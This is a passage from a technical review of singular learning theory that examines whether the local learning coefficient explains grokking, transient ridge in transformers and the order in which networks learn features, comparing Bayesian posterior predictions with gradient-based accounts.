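Cullen and colleagues describe their late-stage formula as a reference value that trained networks can fall below. The generalising coefficient would be below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 distinct units out of 1,024. However, their estimates of the final LLC grew linearly with the width $K$, so the number of distinct units would have to grow with $K$ too. The formulas therefore don't establish that grokking lowers the LLC, and the evidence for it has to come from measurements.

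### What the LLC curves show

They trained the network from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed, so it responded to a change that barely showed in training accuracy, which stayed almost constant.

It is less clear that the true coefficient $\lambda$ fell. Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model and found that the estimates changed by orders of magnitude, so they recommend comparing estimates only at fixed settings. Even then, a drop in curvature can lower the estimate without changing $\lambda$, because of the estimator's localising penalty.

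They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in every direction. The trace and the LLC estimate both peaked before the network generalised and then fell together. Afterwards the trace rose while the LLC estimate kept falling. Curvature alone therefore can't explain the LLC estimate's later decline, but it might explain much of the fall during grokking.

The losses may not have been equal either. Training used weight decay, so the full objective could keep falling after the network had fitted every example. If the generalising solution has smaller weights, weight decay would push the optimiser towards it regardless of the LLC.

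### Sample size and training time

Cullen and colleagues use singular learning theory to ask which phase of a fixed landscape the posterior prefers, and they observe training to find out when SGD moves between phases. They explicitly avoid treating training time as sample size. Separating the two questions is sound, but it means that the theory does not predict how long the memorising plateau lasts.

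Keeping the data set fixed also matters because adding data favours the phase that generalises. A network that has memorised 1,000 examples fits them as well as one that can add, but it will usually fail on the next example. With 53 equally likely answers, each new example adds $\log 53\approx4$ to the free energy of a phase that can only guess on new pairs, but very little to that of a phase that has learned addition. The generalising phase's advantage therefore grows in proportion to $n$, not $\log n$.

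The equal-loss calculation instead treats the training set as the whole distribution and increases the effective sample size $n\beta$. Both solutions then keep zero loss, and their learning coefficients affect which one has more posterior probability.

An analyst could distinguish a late arrival from a Type-B crossing by estimating the local free energy of each phase at the actual training set size. If the generalising phase already has the lower free energy while the network is still memorising, the delay comes from the optimiser. Cullen and colleagues did not make this comparison.

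### Does free energy predict the time to grok?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy also predicts the delay. He borrowed a formula from chemistry, in which the number of steps $r$ between memorising and generalising follows

$$r\propto e^{\beta_{\text{eff}}\Delta F}.$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

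He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. A plot of $\log r$ against $\Delta F$ had a negative slope with a low $R^2$, which he considers consistent with the hypothesis. However, the printed formula gives a positive slope whenever $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is positive. He also states that $\Delta F$ is negative, although a fall in free energy would make it positive under his definition. Depending on which sign he plotted, the result means either that larger drops in free energy happen sooner or that they take longer.

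A more basic problem with the design is that, in chemistry, the energy difference between two states doesn't determine the height of the barrier between them, and the reaction rate depends on that height. Lakkapragada didn't measure barriers and leaves this to future work. He also analysed only the runs that grokked, which excludes any that would have grokked later.

A second test used 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. The sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and he calls the result inconclusive. In a footnote, he mentions another experiment in which a wide network chosen to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a compact model chosen to generalise. These were separate models, so the result doesn't contradict the account of grokking within one network, but it shows that memorising doesn't always mean a higher LLC.

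### Grokking as a transition in the posterior

Rubin and colleagues treat grokking as a change in the posterior that occurs when the sample size, noise or network width varies. They train with Langevin dynamics for long enough to sample the posterior, so their transition does not depend on training time.

Rubin and colleagues track how strongly each hidden unit responds to a useful feature of the target. At first, all units fluctuate around zero response. In the mixed phase, only some units have acquired the feature, and in the last phase, nearly all have. They compare the mixed phase to droplets forming in a vapour. The network can learn gradually in this phase even though each unit is in one of two distinct states.

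In the calculation for modular addition with $p=401$ and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The network's error on the target falls by 30% over this range. In a second task, the target was a linear function plus a cubic correction, and ensembles of 200 trained networks showed a transition near a noise variance of 0.18. The transition became sharper as the networks and data sets grew. These networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas the corresponding infinitely wide network would need about 500,000.

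This is good evidence that a posterior can acquire features abruptly, but it doesn't test the tradeoff between loss and learning coefficient, because the network, the input and the data set grow together, as in the binary perceptron, and $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the calculation. The theory also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which Rubin and colleagues acknowledge removes the gap between training and test performance. The calculated transition therefore starts from a network that hasn't learned the target, rather than one that has memorised its training set. Their experiments on finite data sets do show the gap.

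### General solutions that training later replaces

Some transformers do the opposite, replacing a general solution with a specialised one. Carroll and colleagues observed this in their regression transformers, which can approximate either ridge regression or a solution specialised to the $M$ training tasks. Each network has 2.65 million parameters and receives up to 16 examples of a linear function of eight inputs.

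Carroll and colleagues trained each network for 150,000 steps and tested it on new tasks. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. They call this transient ridge. The next table gives the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest.

| Training tasks $M$ | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
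|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Specialised |
| 32 | 3,180 | Specialised |
| 64 | 9,200 | Specialised |
| 128 | 14,700 | Specialised |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge |

This transition makes generalisation worse, but it fits the principle better than grokking does. It is the intermediate case described earlier, in which the specialised solution has lower loss but higher LLC. Adding tasks shrinks the difference in loss and raises the LLC of the specialised solution, so the posterior should switch later. The first four rows of the table show this delay in training.

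LLC estimates from fully trained networks partly support the account. The LLC of the specialised networks rose with $M$ and overtook that of ridge regression at about the values of $M$ where transient ridge appears. But it stopped rising above $M=32$, which surprised Carroll and colleagues.

LLC estimates made during training are less clear. For some of the smaller values of $M$ that showed transient ridge, the LLC rose sharply around the time the network began to specialise. For larger values, the rise was weaker or absent, and the LLC of every network fell late in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a separate collapse of internal weights may hide the competition between the two solutions.

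The estimates also can't account for the timing. With $M=128$, four examples are usually enough to identify the task, whereas ridge regression needs about eight to determine all the directions. The ideal specialised solution's squared error, averaged over the 16 predictions, is therefore lower by at least about 0.6. Each LLC estimate is an increase in loss multiplied by 30. Always predicting zero gives a loss of about 8, so the estimates can't exceed about 240 unless the sampled networks do worse than always predicting zero. Even a difference of 240 would put the crossing at about 3,200 sequences if the constants are equal. At 1,024 sequences per step, that is roughly three training steps, but the network began to specialise after 14,700.

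Carroll and colleagues developed the explanation for behaviour that was already known. Panwar and colleagues reported the transient solution in 2024, and Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on enough tasks end up at ridge regression. The shrinking difference in loss also follows from the definitions of the two predictors. The LLC comparison was a more independent check, because the specialised networks could have had the lower LLC at every $M$.

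Training also contradicts one prediction of the Bayesian account. For any finite $M$, the specialised solution has the lower loss, so the posterior should eventually favour it if the network can represent it well enough. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression once they reached it. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including too little capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training. They also allow that SGD may not follow the posterior here, and they reach no firm conclusion. Too little training seems unlikely near the threshold, where the loss on new tasks reached its minimum after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps.

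## Whether the tradeoff explains why simple structure is learned first

Networks often learn simple structure before complex structure. The singular model selection principle could explain this order, because simple solutions have low learning coefficients, so the posterior gives them more weight while data are scarce. Other explanations use only the gradients that drive training. Cases where the explanations predict different orders are useful for choosing between them.

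### Ranking features by loss saved per unit of λ

Suppose a network can learn several features independently. Feature $i$ lowers the loss by $g_i$ and raises the learning coefficient by $k_i$, and both quantities add up across features. If the constants are equal, the earlier crossing equation applies to each feature separately, with $R=k_i/g_i$. The posterior therefore acquires features in decreasing order of $g_i/k_i$, the loss reduction per unit of $\lambda$. Here is an invented example with three features.

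| Feature | Loss saved | Added $\lambda$ | Loss saved per unit of $\lambda$ | Critical sample size | Samples from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 10 | 0.02 | 282 | 27 |
| Y | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 90 | 56 |
| Z | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 647 | 520 |

The posterior's order is Y, X, Z, which differs from both the ranking by loss reduction (X, Y, Z) and the ranking by simplicity (Z, Y, X). So the principle does not quite predict "simplest first". Z has the lowest $\lambda$ but comes last because it reduces the loss so little.

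Features that depend on each other have to be ranked as a group. Suppose one part of a circuit lowers the loss by 0.01 on its own and raises the learning coefficient by 2, while the complete circuit lowers the loss by 0.20 and raises the coefficient by 6. The posterior starts to favor the complete circuit over the empty network at about 150 samples, long before it would favor the first part alone, so both parts appear in the posterior at once. Gradient descent may still have to build one part before the other.

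### Explanations that use only gradients

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measured, during training, how much of the information about the correct label in a network's predictions is also in a linear classifier's predictions. On several image and synthetic tasks, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's early progress. As training continued, the network learned more but kept what it shared with the linear classifier.

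In one task, separating the first five classes of the CIFAR-10 image set from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information at the end of the early phase. A random classifier that was equally informative about the label would have accounted for 31%. The 80% figure is somewhat high because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best matched the network. They do not propose a general measure of complexity, and suggest that the right one may depend on the algorithm, the initialisation and the architecture.

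$\lambda$ is probably not the missing measure. In a fully connected ReLU network with bounded inputs, a linear function of $d$ inputs fixes $d+1$ combinations of parameters, and a function with a single kink fixes $d+2$, so their values of $\lambda$ differ by only 1/2. If the kink lowers the loss noticeably, the posterior should stay near the linear function only briefly as the sample size grows. The tradeoff therefore doesn't explain why SGD would begin with a nearly linear classifier.

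A related idea is that networks fit low-order statistics of the data, such as means, before higher-order ones. Two papers on this idea are *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024). *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) concerns the extreme case, in which the learner first gives the best constant answer.

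The learning coefficient often gives the same learning order as this idea. A model of a distribution over 100 inputs has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances to fit. Halving these counts gives coefficients of 50 and 2,525, so the posterior would fit the means first unless fitting the variances and covariances reduced the loss more than 50 times as much.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives a sharper account for targets that depend on only a few of $d$ inputs. Each input $z_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is written as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For example, $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ has leap 1, and $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has leap 4.

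Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on fresh samples needs about $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a target of leap $k$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a negligible set of exceptional targets. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks, a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD. The number of steps depends on $k$ because the gradient at initialisation has a correlation of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ with a product of $k$ inputs. For $d=100$, this is about 1 for a single input and 0.001 for a product of four. Once the network has learned some of the inputs in a product, the others become easier to find.

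They illustrate this with a network of 300 hidden units and 100 inputs, which learns products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs in that order, each containing the previous one. Learning any of the four reduces the squared error by the same amount, so under the principle their order would depend on $\lambda$ alone. A product of more inputs probably needs more units and so has a higher $\lambda$, which gives the same order. The experiment therefore does not favour either explanation.

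*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network trained on data with a shortcut, a simple pattern that usually but not always gives the right answer. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal (XOR), but a third input agrees with the label in most cases. The paper proves that SGD learns the third input first. If exceptions are rare enough, the network still gets nearly all of them wrong at a sample size that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. For a fixed proportion of exceptions, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well.

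The posterior would probably also concentrate on the shortcut before XOR. In this network the shortcut needs two units and XOR needs four, and each unit fixes about $d$ directions, so for $d=100$ the coefficients are roughly 100 and 200. If 1% of cases are exceptions, the best losses are 0.693 for guessing, 0.056 for the shortcut and 0 for XOR. By the working formula, the posterior would then switch to the shortcut at about 1,100 samples and to XOR at about 17,400. This is only a rough comparison, because without label noise the loss has no minimum at finite weights.

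### Cases where the predicted orders differ

The leap account suggests a target on which SGD and the posterior should disagree. Let the target be $z_1z_2z_3z_4+0.1z_5$ with $d=100$ inputs and Gaussian noise of variance 1. Four ReLU units and an output bias can compute the product exactly, so its $\lambda$ is at most about 203. Learning the product reduces the loss by 0.5, and with equal constants the posterior should favor it by about 3,300 samples. The linear term reduces the loss by only 0.005 and has a $\lambda$ of about 50 by itself. Without the product, the posterior would not favor the linear term until about 117,000 samples, so a phase that contains only the linear term should never be the most probable one.

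If the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues is right, SGD does the opposite for large enough $d$. It takes on the order of $d$ steps to find the linear term and $d^3$ to find the product, which is a million for $d=100$. The product adds little complexity relative to how much it reduces the loss, but its gradient at initialisation is very weak.

The Bayesian half of this prediction needs checking, because the neglected constants also grow with $d$. A sampler that follows gradients and starts from random weights would have the same difficulty as SGD in finding the product, so the analyst would have to estimate each phase's free energy separately.

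The initial scale of the weights can also reverse the order in training without affecting the posterior. One example is the model $f(x)=cx_1+abx_2$, where the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the true values are $c=1$ and $ab=3$. Under gradient descent with small steps, $c$ approaches its target at a rate that doesn't depend on the other weights. The product $ab$ follows the equation given earlier for a component of a two-layer linear network. The next table shows when $c$ and $ab$ are each half learned, if $c$ starts at 0 and $a$ and $b$ start equal.

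| Feature | Time if $ab$ starts at 0.1 | Time if $ab$ starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $ab$ | 0.56 | 1.33 |

The network learns the product first from the larger start and the direct weight first from the smaller start. For the posterior, each feature adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, and the product reduces the loss nine times as much as the direct weight does. If the noise variance is 100, the critical sample sizes are about 41 for the product and 647 for the direct weight, wherever training starts. These figures compare separate models with and without each feature, because $ab=0$ is a saddle in the full model.

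The polygon model contains one such disagreement. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.0137 per unit of $\lambda$, while moving to the $5^+$-gon lowers it by 0.0046. The hexagon therefore ranks first under the principle, and the posterior samples of Chen and colleagues moved to it. But their training runs moved to the $5^+$-gon, which requires changing only one bias. In this model, the order in training is explained better by which configurations the gradient can reach than by the tradeoff.

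None of the gradient-based studies above compares SGD with a sampled posterior.

### A Bayesian account of in-context strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also explain the order of learning by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity differently. They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem, each with a fixed set of $D$ tasks. In the simplest problem, the network must predict the next ball drawn from one of $D$ urns, given the earlier draws. The other two are linear regression and classification from examples.

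Each problem has two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy, M, infers which of the $D$ training tasks most likely produced the input. The generalising strategy, G, assumes only the distribution the tasks came from, so it also works on new tasks. For intermediate values of $D$, the networks first behave like G and later like M, as in transient ridge.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies, with weights given by their posterior probabilities. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of M against G are

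$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\left(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta\right).$$

Here $L$ is a strategy's average loss on the training tasks, and $K$ estimates the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. $K$ is the smallest size obtained by compressing the strategy's code and any data it needs with each of four standard compressors. The memorising strategy has to store its $D$ tasks, so $K_M$ grows with $D$, while $K_G$ doesn't. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the networks' behaviour.

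The first term converts training steps into an effective amount of data. Comparisons between SGD and the posterior usually lack such a conversion. If $\alpha=1/2$, for example, four times as many steps count as twice as much data. But the conversion is fitted to each setting rather than derived from the learning rate or the initial weights.

The second term does not grow with the amount of data, so in the working formula it would be part of $\Delta c$ rather than $\Delta\lambda\log n$. This is because the derivation counts only parameters that carry out a strategy exactly and leaves out nearly optimal parameters, which produce the $\log n$ term. A good fit for this model therefore supports some tradeoff between loss and complexity, but not the claim that $\lambda$ is the right measure of complexity.

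The fit is very good. Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 settings with 11 training runs each, and fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$. Averaged over settings, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression and agreed with 92% of their predictions for classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without $\alpha$, the model predicted that the networks would memorise much sooner than they did.

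The held-out 20% lies on the same grid of steps and tasks as the rest, so predicting it is a mild test. A harder test was to predict how long a network generalises before it memorises. The model predicts that this time grows faster than linearly with $D$, which is what happened in runs of up to ten million steps. In the two longest cases, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

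The complexity measure failed in three classification settings. The two strategies' compressed sizes were about equal for small $D$, but the networks strongly favoured memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising code by 5 in those settings only, and even then the model gave memorising too little weight in some cases. The model also doesn't cover the start of training, before either strategy describes the network well, so it can't explain the first structure a network learns.

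Their results on learning rates show that the optimiser has an effect. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped short of the memorising strategy that the posterior should eventually choose. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted path. But in the regression problem, this worked when the rate first rose over 500 steps and failed when it first rose over 5,000. The tasks and the strategies' complexities were the same in both runs, so the tradeoff alone can't explain the difference.

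### Whether λ can be made to fit any order

If the increase in $\lambda$ for each feature is unconstrained, an analyst who estimates it after training can make the tradeoff fit whatever order occurred. For any observed order and any positive reductions in loss, some set of increases in $\lambda$ makes the loss reduction per unit of $\lambda$ fall from each feature to the next.

Estimating how much each feature adds to the learning coefficient still leaves much of this freedom. In the three-feature example, suppose the model learned the features in the order Z, Y, X, which contradicts the prediction. If the estimate for Z were 0.1 instead of 1, its critical sample size would fall from 647 to 36, and the observed order would fit. Errors of this size are realistic, since the published estimate of the learning coefficient for the $5^+$-gon was off by 1.4.

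Estimates along a training run also have a selection problem, because they describe only the solutions that SGD reached, in the form SGD built them. The posterior might concentrate on a simpler solution with the same loss, or on one that includes a low-complexity feature SGD never finds. The product of four inputs could be such a feature, and LLC estimates from a run that missed it would not reveal it.

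The objection is weaker when the coefficient was not estimated from the run. Chen and colleagues had exact values of the coefficient for the pentagon and hexagon, so they could not adjust them to match the posterior samples. Elliott and colleagues also tested a prediction from theory in the gridworld, but it concerns only the direction of change, which the gradient-based accounts also predict.

In a fair test, the analyst would build a separate small network for each feature, calculate how much the feature lowers the loss and how much complexity it adds, and publish the predicted learning order with error bars before training the combined network. The analyst would then change something that should have different effects under the competing explanations.

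| Change | Effect on the posterior | Effect on SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | None | Some features come later, possibly in a different order |
| Adding $z_1z_2$ to the target $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | Critical sample size still grows roughly like $d\log d$ | Steps fall from order $d^3$ to order $d$ |
| Making one feature useful more often | That feature comes earlier | That feature usually comes earlier |

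The first two changes can separate the explanations, but the third can't, because a feature that is useful more often both lowers the loss more and has a stronger gradient.
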